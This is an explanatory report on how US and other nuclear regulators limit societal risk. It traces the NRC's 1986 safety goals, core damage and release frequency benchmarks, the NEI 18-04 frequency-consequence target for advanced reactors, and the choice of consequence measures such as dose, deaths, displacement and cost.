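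Following the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, Schaerlaekens favours three rules in order of priority: dismiss extremely remote possibilities, avoid catastrophes, and only then minimise expected deaths. This would justify the Flemish criterion, which has a cut-off at 1,000 casualties that no site may exceed at any frequency. A regulator who followed the rules literally would accept any number of ordinary deaths to prevent one realistic catastrophe. Someone would also have to decide which catastrophes are realistic, which would bring back the boundary between credible and incredible accidents that Farmer wanted to remove.

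## Why did the US regulator set no numerical limit on societal risk in 1986?

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed a disutility function for American reactors in 1980, seventeen years before Evans and Verlander recommended scoring accidents with one. The committee suggested numerical limits on the expected deaths from each reactor, with extra weight for large accidents. The NRC's commissioners then debated safety goals for six years. The policy they adopted in August 1986 includes a goal for societal risk, but measures it by the average risk to a person living near the plant. That average does not depend on how many people live there.

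### Proposals for a limit on total deaths

The accident at Three Mile Island started the debate. The committee recommended numerical safety goals in May 1979, and a presidential commission on the accident urged the NRC to explain its safety philosophy. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, the committee proposed limits in 1980 on how often a reactor's fuel could melt, how often a melt could lead to a large release, the risk to any individual, and total deaths. Each limit had two levels, a ceiling that no plant should exceed and a lower goal.

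The committee used coal as its benchmark for total deaths. It cited an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which a large reactor generates in about 14 months at full power. It proposed a ceiling of ten delayed cancer deaths for the same output from a reactor, and a goal of two. The figures for early deaths were one-fifth as high, and the committee applied a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 to them. Raising the number of deaths to this power, as with HSE's later exponent of 1.4, makes the imaginary plant B about six times worse than plant A, although both average 0.01 deaths a year. Squaring the number of deaths would make it 10,000 times worse.

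These limits were generous. WASH-1400's estimates imply about 0.02 eventual cancer deaths per year of reactor operation, roughly a hundredth of the committee's goal. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, proposed a much stricter limit of 0.1 deaths a year for each 1,000 megawatts of capacity. So the nuclear industry did not object in principle to a numerical limit on total deaths.

Two engineers at General Atomic, a reactor company, proposed a criterion line. At a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year, one version allowed accidents with 100 eventual cancer deaths, and a stricter version allowed only 0.1. This thousandfold difference suggests there was little agreement about where such a line belonged. Only the committee's proposal formally reached the commissioners.

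### From the 1982 draft to the final policy

The draft policy of February 1982 included none of these limits on total deaths. It proposed that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risks people already faced, and that the frequency of a large-scale core melt should be below 10⁻⁴ a year. For improvements beyond these levels, it suggested spending up to $1,000 per man-rem of collective dose avoided.

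In 1983 the Commission issued a revised version for a two-year trial. It dropped a requirement that societal risks be "as low as reasonably achievable" and told staff not to use the goals in licensing. The staff compared a few earlier decisions with the goals and found the decisions generally consistent with them, although the result depended on how they applied the goals and treated uncertainty.

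The final policy has two qualitative goals. Individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant. Societal risks should be comparable to or less than those of generating electricity by "viable competing technologies", and should not add significantly to other societal risks.

Two quantitative health objectives support these goals:

| | Prompt death | Death from cancer |
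|---|---|---|
| Whose risk counts | An average person within one mile of the site boundary | The population within ten miles of the plant |
| Limit | 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents | 0.1% of the risk of death from cancer from all other causes |
| Usual value | 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year | 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year |

Figures from WASH-1400 show roughly where the usual values come from. Accidents killed about 115,000 Americans a year, out of a little over 200 million, so the average yearly risk was about 5 × 10⁻⁴. For cancer, the study expected 17,000 deaths a year among ten million people, or about 2 × 10⁻³ each. Taking 0.1% of each gives

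0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year for prompt death

0.001 × 2 × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year for cancer

If nobody lives within a mile of the boundary, the analyst assumes that somebody lives one mile away, so a site with no near neighbors does not pass automatically.

### The same reactor at two sites

Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor has one possible severe accident, with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year. The accident would give people within ten miles an average 1-in-20 chance of a fatal cancer, and people between ten and fifty miles away a 1-in-1,000 chance. The company could build the reactor at a remote site or at one with a hundred times as many people around it.

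| | Remote site | Crowded site |
|---|---|---|
| People within 10 miles | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| People from 10 to 50 miles away | 50,000 | 5 million |
| Average yearly risk within 10 miles | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Cancer deaths within 10 miles if the accident happens | 100 | 10,000 |
| Cancer deaths from 10 to 50 miles away | 50 | 5,000 |
| Expected cancer deaths a year | 0.0015 | 0.15 |

Under the cancer objective, the calculated risk is a quarter of the limit at both sites. The analyst averages the risk over everyone within ten miles, so the size of the population does not affect the result. Where people live within that circle can still matter, since some will be closer to the plant or more often downwind. The calculation excludes deaths beyond ten miles.

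The crowded site would have failed two other tests that the remote site would have passed. The crowded one exceeds the Atomic Industrial Forum's limit of 0.1 deaths a year, while the remote one is far below it. A criterion line with a slope of −1 through General Atomic's more lenient point would allow 15,000 deaths at a frequency of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ a year. The accident at the crowded site is 15 times as frequent as that line allows. Both sites would have met the committee's goal of two cancer deaths, so a limit on total deaths makes a difference only if it is low enough.

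The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had pointed out the problem in July 1985, when it wrote that the cancer objective was "not a societal risk goal but an individual risk goal" because the number of people affected did not matter. Yet it agreed with NRC staff that the final policy should use a radius of ten miles instead of the fifty in the 1983 version. A larger radius would have made the objective easier to meet. At the crowded site, extending the radius to fifty miles adds 5,000 deaths but also 5 million people, so the average risk is 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ a year and the reactor would look 17 times safer than it does at ten miles.

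### The Commission's reasons

The Commission thought it had set a number for societal risk. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, reproduces most of the 1986 text in a proposed revision. According to that text, protecting individuals "inherently provides substantial societal protection", but the Commission had also decided to limit societal risk and believed that the 0.1% ratio reflected both goals.

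William Travers, the NRC's senior staff official, had defended this approach a year earlier in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000). He acknowledged that overall societal risk "is not considered directly", but thought it appropriate to measure the risk reactors add as a fraction of other risks, because the goal is that they should not add significantly to those risks. In the example, other causes of cancer kill about four people a year near the remote site and 400 near the crowded one. The reactor adds an average of 0.025% to the number of cancer deaths in both places.

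This defence applies to only half of the societal goal. The other half compares nuclear power with other ways of generating electricity, and neither health objective covers that comparison. It requires total deaths for a given amount of electricity, the measure the committee had used for its limits in 1980. The fraction is also an average over time. The 400 other deaths happen every year, while the reactor would most likely cause either no deaths for thousands of years or 10,000 in a single accident.

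The Commission also cited large uncertainties and gaps in the data, so it treated the objectives as "aiming points" and did not let them replace existing regulations. Uncertainty is a good reason to avoid a rigid limit, but it affects individual risk as well as societal risk, since estimates of both depend on the frequency of the accident and the size of the release. Total deaths are harder to estimate mainly because they include the effects of small doses to many people far from the plant.

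Some of the disagreement in 1986 was about whether the policy should contain any numbers. NRC staff had wanted to omit the health objectives as separate statements, and the committee objected. The committee's members disagreed about whether nuclear power should have to be safer than its competitors or only comparably safe. Commissioners James Asselstine and Frederick Bernthal agreed to the final policy but added their own views.

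The NRC does take population size into account when it assesses the costs and benefits of a new safety requirement, because staff add up the doses to everyone within fifty miles. In the example, preventing the accident would be worth 100 times as much at the crowded site. Callan (1998), in *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*, noted that the agency was therefore measuring societal risk in two inconsistent ways. But before staff compare its costs and benefits, an improvement usually has to pass a screening test based on core damage and containment failure. A measure that greatly reduced the harm to a nearby city could fail this test if it made core damage only slightly less likely.

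### How core damage and release frequency became the working limits

The health objectives are awkward to use on individual plants because the analyst has to estimate the doses and deaths from each accident, so the NRC looked for simpler measures. The final policy had dropped the 1983 objective for core melts, but in 1990 the Commission called a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁴ a year "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". For new versions of existing reactor types, it also accepted a target that the chance of containment failure after core damage be no more than one in ten.

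The 1986 policy also proposed a guideline that large releases should have a frequency below 10⁻⁶ a year, but it did not define "large". In 1989, staff suggested defining a large release as one that could cause an early death outside the site. That definition would have come close to setting a limit on the F-N curve at N = 1.

The staff spent several years on the definition and found that any version would be far stricter than the health objectives. Suppose 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant, and a release with a frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year would kill one of them. That release alone would reach the guideline's limit, but each person's average risk would be only 10⁻⁹ a year, one five-hundredth of the objective for prompt death. The guideline was stricter because it counted the full frequency of an accident, however few of the neighbours the accident killed. In 1993 the Commission allowed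 the staff to stop work on the definition, partly because it did not want a supporting measure to become a new and tougher safety goal.

The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for power companies, introduced the term "large early release frequency" in 1995. Two years later NRC staff proposed a guideline of 10⁻⁵ a year for it, having concluded from existing risk assessments that this was low enough to meet the objective for prompt death. Combined with a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year, the guideline means that at most one core damage accident in ten leads to a large early release.

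In practice, core damage frequency became more than a substitute for the health objectives, because its working limit could be at least ten times stricter than they required. Callan's paper includes a 1996 letter in which the committee warned that a limit derived from the health objectives alone could be above 10⁻³ a year, which would allow more than one damaged core every ten years across 100 reactors. The committee wanted to keep the limit of 10⁻⁴ and make it a fundamental goal. The NRC's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, pointed out that several operating plants did not meet that limit by their own estimates.

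### Attempts to reopen the question

The committee's request led to a wider review of the 1986 policy. In his paper, Callan asked whether the NRC should change how it measured societal risk and add a goal for land contamination, a major consequence of the Chernobyl accident. A land goal would show that contamination mattered, but it might seem to shift attention away from public health. Callan observed that the commissioners had approved the 1986 policy without such a goal while Chernobyl was fresh in their minds. He made no recommendation on either point.

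A public workshop in November 1999 produced no strong support for changing the policy. A representative of Public Citizen, a consumer group, feared that the NRC would use revised goals to relax its regulations. Industry representatives said the original policy had worked well and opposed promoting the core damage figure to a fundamental goal.

In March 2000 Travers advised against a new goal for societal impact or land contamination, arguing that existing models were too weak to predict contamination and collective dose far from a plant. But the NRC was already using estimates of collective dose out to fifty miles in its cost-benefit analyses. If those estimates were good enough to help decide whether a company should pay for an improvement, they could presumably have supported a non-binding goal.

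Travers suggested adding a sentence that there should be "no adverse impact on the environment". The Commission rejected this and asked instead for a statement that the NRC would consider the need to minimise such impacts. In 2001 the Commission declined to issue the revised policy because it wanted staff to work on other uses of risk information first. The 1986 text has not changed since.

The Fukushima accident in 2011 revived the argument about land. In August 2012 NRC staff gave the commissioners three options: leave the rules unchanged, update the guidance on cost-benefit analysis, or explore larger changes, which could include a policy on property damage modelled on the safety goals. The committee favoured exploring larger changes, although three members preferred to update the guidance. In March 2013 the Commission chose to update the guidance. It said that economic consequences should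 not have the same regulatory standing as the adequate protection of public health and safety.

In March 2023, NRC staff submitted a draft licensing rule for advanced reactors that would have required applicants to meet the agency's existing health objectives. The agency had always used these objectives to inform its decisions, never as a requirement (White, 2024, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*). The commissioners rejected the proposed requirement, and one of them, David Wright, voted to let applicants propose their own risk measures.

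## Why have frequency-consequence targets returned for advanced reactors, and how do they work?

Core damage frequency works as a limit for today's large American reactors because their fuel is similar enough for engineers to agree on what counts as damage. They all use solid pellets in metal tubes cooled by ordinary water. *Use of risk measures in design and licensing of future reactors* (Jamali, 2010) gives the example of the tubes exceeding 2,200°F. Several companies now want to build reactors for which such a threshold is hard to define, and the NRC has accepted a method for licensing them that plots each accident sequence separately, as Farmer did in 1967.

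A molten salt reactor can run on liquid fuel, so melting is no sign of an accident. In its reply to public comments on a new licensing rule, the NRC (2026) acknowledged that "core damage" may have no useful meaning for such designs. High-temperature gas-cooled reactors use small fuel particles with coatings that hold in radioactive material. Some of it can seep through the coatings over time, so damage is a matter of degree. A microreactor's core is so small that even severe damage might release too little to harm anyone off the site. A core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year would therefore imply much less risk to the public from a microreactor than from a large plant.

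The radiation dose to a person at the edge of the site has the same meaning for all these designs. It can also measure the consequences of accidents that involve several reactors at once, or radioactive material outside the core, such as stored waste.

### Gas-cooled reactors and NUREG-1860

Developers of gas-cooled reactors had been using frequency-consequence criteria since the 1980s. Jamali cites a set that General Atomics wrote for a modular design, and the NRC staff's draft review of that design, both from 1989. Later examples came from Europe, South Africa and South Korea.

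In December 2007 the NRC published a study, known by its number NUREG-1860, with a curve meant for all future designs. The curve was a series of steps:

| Dose at the site boundary from one accident sequence | Highest "acceptable" yearly frequency |
|---|---|
| 1 to 25 rem | 10⁻⁴ |
| 25 to 100 rem | 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 to 300 rem | 10⁻⁶ |
| 300 to 500 rem | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Above 500 rem | 10⁻⁷ |

The Commission had already told its staff to test the concept on an actual reactor design. Jamali, a Department of Energy official on loan to the NRC in late 2008, thought this was a mistake.

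In one example, Jamali compares two reactors with the same total risk. The first has ten accident sequences, each with a dose of 30 rem and a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The second has a single sequence with the same dose and a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year. The stepped limit at 30 rem is 10⁻⁵ a year, so the first reactor passes and the second fails. Okrent had found the same weakness in Farmer's line, but Jamali also pointed out which designs it would penalise. A simple reactor that cools itself without pumps has fewer accident sequences, so each one accounts for a larger share of the total frequency. The limit would therefore be easier for a complicated reactor to meet, although NRC policy encourages simple ones.

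Jamali also argued that estimates for single sequences are less certain than the total for a plant, because errors partly cancel when the sequences are added together. This holds for independent errors, but not for a mistake that affects every sequence. Suppose an applicant calculates that a broken coolant pipe in a gas-cooled reactor falls in the "acceptable" region. A critic could reply that few such reactors have ever run, their pipes get unusually hot, and nobody knows well how much radioactive material would escape. Accounting for any of these points might move the sequence into the "unacceptable" region. One disputed estimate could then block approval of a design that was safer overall than the reactors already running, some of which would probably fail the same test.

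Jamali thought passing could also do harm, if designers stopped looking for improvements once a sequence was in the "acceptable" region. Jamali would have kept the diagram only as a designer's tool and replaced the line with a blurred band about a factor of ten wide. If a sequence fell above the band, the designer would consider another safety feature. The regulator would take no position on the band and would judge the plant on traditional engineering requirements, supported by plant-wide risk totals. But for a reactor that nobody has built, those totals depend on the same uncertain list of sequences.

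### NEI 18-04 and its target

The current method also grew out of gas-cooled reactor work. Congress had backed the Next Generation Nuclear Plant project, and a later group of utilities, the Licensing Modernization Project, adapted the plant project's methods to other kinds of reactor. The Department of Energy shared the cost. The result was the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2019), known as NEI 18-04.

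In August 2019 an NEI director, Tschiltz, asked the NRC to endorse a revised version of NEI 18-04 (*Request for NRC Endorsement of NEI 18-04, Rev. 1*, 2019). The NRC endorsed it in June 2020 through Regulatory Guide 1.233, *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive, Risk-Informed, and Performance-Based Methodology* (2020). The guide covers reactors cooled by something other than ordinary water. Companies do not have to follow it, but the NRC accepts the method if they do.

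The method begins with a probabilistic risk assessment. Regulators have standard lists of accidents for water-cooled reactors, but these do not fit a reactor cooled by helium or molten salt, so the designer has to work out what could go wrong. Analysts then group the accident sequences into families. NEI puts sequences in the same family if they start in a similar way, challenge the same safety functions and end with a similar release or no release. A family's frequency is the sum of its members' frequencies.

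The analysts estimate each family's frequency per plant-year, where a plant may contain several reactors, so a company cannot lower the figure by splitting the plant's output among smaller units. They also estimate the dose that a person at the site boundary would receive in the 30 days after the release began. Both estimates have a mean and a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The mean frequency puts the family in one of three classes:

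| Class | Mean frequency per plant-year |
|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | 10⁻² or more |
| Design basis event | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² |
| Beyond design basis event | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ |

If the range crosses a boundary, analysts evaluate the family in both classes. They keep even rarer families in the assessment to look for "cliff-edge effects", where a small change in conditions makes an accident much worse. The NRC warned applicants not to treat 5 × 10⁻⁷ as a hard cut-off, which would have made it a new numerical boundary between credible and incredible accidents.

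Next, the analysts plot every family against the frequency-consequence target, or F-C target. This is a line on logarithmic axes through a few anchor points, which NEI took mostly from existing rules:

| Frequency per plant-year | Dose at the site boundary | Basis | Frequency × dose (rem a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 rem | Yearly dose limit for the public | 0.1 |
| 10⁻¹ | 1 rem | Level at which emergency action may be needed | 0.1 |
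| 10⁻² | 1 rem | Same | 0.01 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 25 rem | Reference dose in the reactor licensing rules | 0.0025 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 750 rem | Health objective for early death | 0.0004 |

Between the first two points, frequency times dose is constant. The line is then vertical at 1 rem down to a frequency of 10⁻². Below that frequency, it slopes so that larger doses must be disproportionately rare. The 750 rem point follows from the health objective of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, because a dose that large would kill almost anyone who received it.

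In a working draft, the Licensing Modernization Project's *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Guidance for Non-Light Water Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2018) compared the sloping part of the target with Farmer's line. It stated that the slope exceeded −1.5, the most conservative that Farmer had proposed. That is only half right. From 1 to 25 rem the slope is

−log(10⁻² / 10⁻⁴) / log(25 / 1) ≈ −1.43

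and from 25 to 750 rem it is about −1.56. The first stretch is slightly less steep than Farmer's line and the second slightly steeper. NEI left the comparison out of its list of reasons for the target in 2019, but the resemblance is close.

The 25 rem point has a weaker basis than its long history suggests. Regulators use that dose to judge a containment building and the size of a site, assuming that the core has melted but the building is intact. They assign no frequency to this assumed accident. Jamali objected to pairing 25 rem with 10⁻⁴ a year because many of the accidents that plants are traditionally designed for are demonstrably rarer. The NRC acknowledged that the anchor points differ from the regulations in their units, timescales and distances.

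The new target is also more lenient than the stepped 2007 target. Between 1 and 750 rem it allows frequencies at least as high, and at 30 rem it allows about 7.5 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻⁵. Both of Jamali's reactors would be below the new target.

### Plotting one sequence

Imagine a plant with four gas-cooled reactors. A helium pipe leaks in any one of them at a frequency of 2 × 10⁻³ a year, and the powered cooling system then fails to start with a probability of 5 × 10⁻³. The frequency of this family is

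4 × 2 × 10⁻³ × 5 × 10⁻³ = 4 × 10⁻⁵ per plant-year

Heat still escapes through the reactor vessel to a passive cooling system, which needs no power, so the mean dose at the boundary is only 1.5 rem. The 95th percentiles are 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for frequency and 5 rem for dose.

The family's mean frequency makes it a beyond design basis event, but the analysts also evaluate it as a design basis event because the upper estimate of its frequency is above 10⁻⁴ a year. The target at 1.5 rem is about 5.6 × 10⁻³ a year, which is 140 times the plotted frequency.

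The family still needs further attention despite that margin. NEI calls a family "risk-significant" if its frequency is at least 1% of the target and its dose is above 2.5 millirem, about a tenth of what people receive from natural background radiation in 30 days. This test uses the upper estimates. At 5 rem the target is 10⁻³ a year, and the leak's frequency of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ is 12% of that, so the leak is risk-significant. With the mean estimates, its frequency would have been 0.7% of the target, and it would not have counted as risk-significant.

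The analysts then ask which equipment keeps the point below the target. Suppose the dose would be 60 rem if the passive cooling failed too. At 60 rem the target is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ a year. If the analysts assume that the passive cooling always fails, the frequency is 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, which is above the target. The plant therefore depends on the passive cooling to meet the target, and the designer would probably class the cooling as "safety-related", the category with the strictest requirements.

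The analysts then test the safety-related equipment in a more traditional way. They reanalyze each design basis event assuming that only this equipment works, with cautious values for everything else. The 95th percentile of the dose has to stay within 25 rem. Other equipment that matters to the risk gets "special treatment", such as reliability targets and extra testing, and the rest only has to meet normal industrial standards.

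The last step is to judge defence in depth, the principle that public protection should not depend on any single barrier or system. A panel from several disciplines reviews each family and looks for at least two independent features that prevent or limit the release. In the example, its members might ask what would happen if the calculations for the passive cooling were wrong. They can require design changes even if every point is well below the target.

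This review has to make up for a rule that the method drops. Designers of older reactors had to assume that one safety component failed in every design accident, however reliable it was. The NRC agreed that this "single-failure criterion" was unnecessary here, mainly because the risk assessment already covers combinations of failures. Jamali had worried about relying on risk assessment in this way. Existing reactors had generous safety margins before anyone calculated their risks, and those margins protected them from dangers nobody had thought of. A new design based on its risk assessment may have smaller margins.

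### What the target leaves out

NEI answered Jamali's complaint about labels by calling the two sides of the line "Increasing Risk" and "Decreasing Risk". It states that the line does not separate acceptable results from unacceptable ones, and the NRC repeats the warning. The line still constrains designers in practice, because NEI describes the objective as keeping every family within it, and a designer with a family above it has to explain why.

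The target also differs from a limit on an F-N curve. Each point represents a separate family, as on an f-N plot. The horizontal axis shows the dose to one person at the boundary, so the number of people living beyond it doesn't affect a point's position. The imaginary reactor that would cause 150 deaths at a remote site and 15,000 at a crowded one would have the same point at both sites. Separate siting rules deal with nearby towns.

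NEI added three limits on the combined risk from all families. The total frequency of doses above 100 millirem at the site boundary must not exceed one per plant-year, and the plant must meet both of the 1986 health objectives. Because these limits apply to totals, they address much of Jamali's main objection. NEI explains that the first limit controls frequent, minor releases, while the health objectives work best for rare, severe ones, which leaves weaker control over releases in between.

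Take a plant with forty families that each give 30 rem at the boundary, at half the target frequency. Together they have a frequency of

40 × 3.75 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.5 × 10⁻³ a year

which is twenty times what the target allows for one family. The plant easily meets the 100-millirem limit. It meets the early-death limit too, because 30 rem is too little to kill anyone quickly. Suppose the average person within ten miles receives 1 rem, and that this adds a 1-in-2,000 chance of fatal cancer, a common assumption. The average yearly risk is then 7.5 × 10⁻⁷, well under the cancer objective of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The plant passes everything, though it would expose somebody at the boundary to 30 rem about once in 670 years.

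All forty families in such a plant would still count as risk-significant under the method. If the families resembled one another, the analysts should have combined them, and the combined family would be far above the target. The result therefore depends on how similar two sequences must be to share a family. Jamali had predicted that regulators would struggle to hold different designers to the same level of detail.

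A cumulative curve of dose would show a frequency of 1.5 × 10⁻³ at 30 rem however the analysts grouped the sequences. The method already limits one point on such a curve, at 100 millirem. NEI also lists the total frequency of exceeding a given boundary dose among the acceptable measures of a plant's overall risk. A designer could calculate this frequency at every dose from estimates the method already requires.

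### An early application

X-energy, an American reactor company, has used the NEI method for its Xe-100, a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. Four Xe-100s would supply electricity and steam to a Dow chemical works in Calhoun County, Texas. In October 2026 the NRC staff completed its review of the construction application. The resulting *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) found that the application generally conformed to the guidance for reactors of this kind, with some acceptable variations, and supported a construction permit.

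The staff reviewed a preliminary design and found reasonable assurance that the final design would have an adequate safety margin, but the frequencies and doses behind the plotted points can still change before the plant runs. Approval at this stage shows that a company can get through a licensing review with the method, but not that the estimates are accurate. Showing that would take far more operating experience than these reactors have.

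### Part 53 and the choice of metric

The NRC wrote Regulatory Guide 1.233 for its older licensing rules. In March 2026 it completed Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors. In 2024 the commissioners had refused to write the health objectives into Part 53. Instead, it requires "comprehensive risk metrics", which measure the total risk from a plant, and a performance level for each metric. The applicant chooses the metrics and levels, and the NRC decides whether to accept them.

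The F-C target would not meet the requirement by itself because it covers only one event family at a time. But the NRC says applicants can use Regulatory Guide 1.233, which includes the three whole-plant limits. They can also use the health objectives alone, or core damage frequency for designs where it makes sense. A company that follows the NEI method will therefore use the health objectives that the commissioners kept out of the rule.

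Under this arrangement, a company can propose a full F-N curve, or a cumulative curve of dose, as its metric, but it would have to persuade the NRC that the curve and its limit were suitable. In August 2026 the NRC published a draft guide on acceptable ways to develop these measures, DG-1443, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), and took comments until 21 September. The older rules are changing as well. In *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Patel (2026) reported in July on a 553-page proposal that may be the agency's most consequential licensing reform in a generation.

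Critics of the flexible approach include safety campaigners and people who want to build reactors. According to the NRC, the Union of Concerned Scientists called the requirement subjective and thought it would make it harder to ensure that new reactors were as safe as existing ones. Another commenter argued that similar applicants could face different standards, and that it was unrealistic to expect a company to invent a risk measure and get it approved within a single application when the NRC had needed years to develop its own. This commenter thought most companies would fall back on the health objectives. Michael Keller of Hybrid Power Technologies wanted the whole section deleted, and called it a back-door way of bringing those objectives in.

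The NRC replied that no one has to invent new measures, because existing ones are available, and that no single requirement determines whether a plant is safe enough. This reasonably answers the complaint about workload, but it addresses the concern about consistency less well, since two companies could still choose measures that are hard to compare.

Some supporters of flexibility wanted the draft rule to allow more of it. White, of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, thinks a comprehensive metric could complete a set of rules for any technology. In its comments on the draft, the alliance asked the NRC to make clear that qualitative measures would count too. NEI wanted the requirement moved from the rule into guidance, so that each kind of reactor could use what suited it. The NRC refused, saying this would remove a foundation of the new system.

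For microreactors, NEI suggested a limit on the consequences of one bounding accident or a small set of them. It told the NRC that several of these designs are expected to have "no credible accidents" that could give anyone off the site more than 100 rem. Such a limit may be easy to check and meet for a very small core. But the designer would have to decide which accidents are credible, as under the rule Farmer set out to replace.

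## What should the consequence axis measure?

The American target plots each accident by the dose to one person, and the Dutch line limits accidents by the number of people they kill. Neither would count the loss of a town whose residents all escaped in time but could never go home. Analysts and regulators have used at least seven measures of harm, listed here roughly in the order an analyst would calculate them:

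| Measure | What the analyst has to model | What it misses | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactivity released | The accident inside the plant | Where the release goes and who is there | Canada, Finland, Japan, South Korea |
| Dose to a person at the boundary | Also the weather and how long the person stays | How many people live farther away | United States, Britain, Netherlands, Switzerland |
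| Early deaths | Also the population, evacuation and medical care | Cancer, lost homes, damaged land | Netherlands, for group risk |
| Later cancers | Also doses far from the plant and the effect of small doses | Lost homes, damaged land | Britain, which counts them with early deaths |
| People displaced | Contamination, and officials' decisions on evacuation and return | Harm to people who stay | Canada, in defining a large release |
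| Land contaminated | Where radioactive material settles and how long it stays | Harm to people | Switzerland, in its national risk analysis |
| Money | All of the above, with a price for each harm | Who bears the loss, and anything without a price | Switzerland, and US cost-benefit analyses |

Of the possible consequence measures, the amount of radioactive material released needs the least modelling. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) reports that several countries count a release as large if it exceeds 100 terabecquerels (100 trillion radioactive decays per second) of caesium-137, a fission product that can contaminate soil for decades. Japan aims to keep the frequency of such releases below 10⁻⁶ a year, as Canada does for new plants, and Finland's figure is 5 × 10⁻⁷. But these limits don't depend on how far a release exceeds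 the threshold.

*KKW-Unfall*, from the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection, explains that each level of the international scale for nuclear events is ten times as severe as the one below, and that the accident levels rise with the amount of radioactive material released. Chernobyl and Fukushima both reached the top level, although acute radiation sickness killed 28 people within months of the Chernobyl accident and nobody after Fukushima.

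Dose is closer to actual harm, and regulators can adjust dose limits for the people exposed. Gordon and colleagues report that the Dutch limits for children under 16 are 40% of those for everyone else. Switzerland's *Nuclear Energy Ordinance* allows a dose of at most 100 millisieverts, or 10 rem, from a single accident with a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year. The American target at that frequency is 25 rem.

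### Fukushima on different axes

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. The accident's place on a diagram depends heavily on the measure:

| Measure | Fukushima |
|---|---|
| Early deaths from radiation | 0 |
| Deaths in the prefecture linked to the disaster's aftermath | More than 2,300 |
| People displaced, at the peak in 2012 | About 165,000 |
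| Caesium-137 released | 6,000 to 20,000 terabecquerels |
| Cost | 23.4 trillion yen, or about $160 billion |

Fukushima caused no early deaths, so it can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis of early deaths, which has no zero. It lies a little above 10⁵ on an axis of people displaced and above 10¹¹ on an axis of cost in dollars. Measured by release, it was 60 to 200 times the threshold Japan now uses.

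The death and displacement figures come from Japanese officials and include some harm from the earthquake and tsunami. The 2,300 deaths are cases where the authorities accepted that the disaster had contributed, such as frail patients who died after leaving a hospital or nursing home. The 165,000 displaced people include some who left without an order.

The cost is the Japanese government's 2023 estimate for compensation, decontamination, waste storage and dismantling the plant. Its earlier estimates were 11 trillion yen in 2013 and 21.5 trillion in 2016, so a point on a cost axis can keep moving for years after the accident. A Swiss government brochure, *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2015*, gives 187 billion francs, or roughly $187 billion at the time.

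The Dutch criterion line permits very different accident frequencies depending on which deaths are counted. Gordon and colleagues explain that Dutch group risk covers only deaths caused directly by high doses, which excludes later cancers. Under that definition, the line would permit an accident like Fukushima every year. If all 2,300 deaths counted, it would permit one about every five billion years. The separate Dutch limit on individual risk includes cancer, so a plant that often had such accidents would still break the rules.

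Displacement captures more of what happened at Fukushima, but it depends on government policy as well as on the reactor. If officials order people to leave at a lower dose, more people lose their homes and fewer receive a dose that might cause cancer. The same release then plots farther right if the axis measures displacement, but farther left if it measures cancers. An analyst who wants to predict displacement has to guess what officials would decide during an emergency and when they would let people return.

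### Cancers from small doses

Studies of people who received 100 millisieverts or more show higher rates of cancer. At much lower doses, any effect is too small to measure reliably against the cancers people get anyway. Analysts usually assume that the risk is proportional to the dose, however small the dose is.

Suppose an accident gives 10,000 people near a plant 100 millisieverts each, and 10 million people farther away one millisievert each, less than most people receive from natural sources in a year. Using the earlier assumption that 10 millisieverts (1 rem) adds a 1-in-2,000 chance of fatal cancer, the expected deaths are

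10,000 × 1/200 = 50 near the plant

10,000,000 × 1/20,000 = 500 farther away

Ten of every eleven deaths therefore come from doses whose effect nobody has measured. If the analyst ignores doses below 10 millisieverts, the total falls from 550 deaths to 50. Under a criterion line with a slope of −2, that change alone would raise the permitted frequency by a factor of 121.

*EUNUPRI2019* (Piguet, 2019) studies major accidents at Swiss reactors and the nearby French plant at Bugey, using the weather on each day of 2017. *What a Swiss nuclear disaster could do to Europe* (Misicka) reports that a meltdown in Switzerland would affect 16 to 24 million Europeans and kill 12,500 to 31,100 of them through cancer and heart problems. That is an average risk of death of about one in a thousand for each person affected. An anti-nuclear campaign group requested and paid for the study. The Swiss nuclear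 industry replied that the plants can cope with severe accidents, which concerns how often a large release would happen but doesn't challenge the estimate of its consequences.

The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation advised in 2012 against multiplying very small doses by large populations to predict deaths. But leaving these deaths out means assuming that small doses are harmless, which nobody has shown either. A regulator who wants to include later cancers on the axis could plot two curves, one with the small doses and one without, and check whether the plant passes on both.

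### Accidents as warnings

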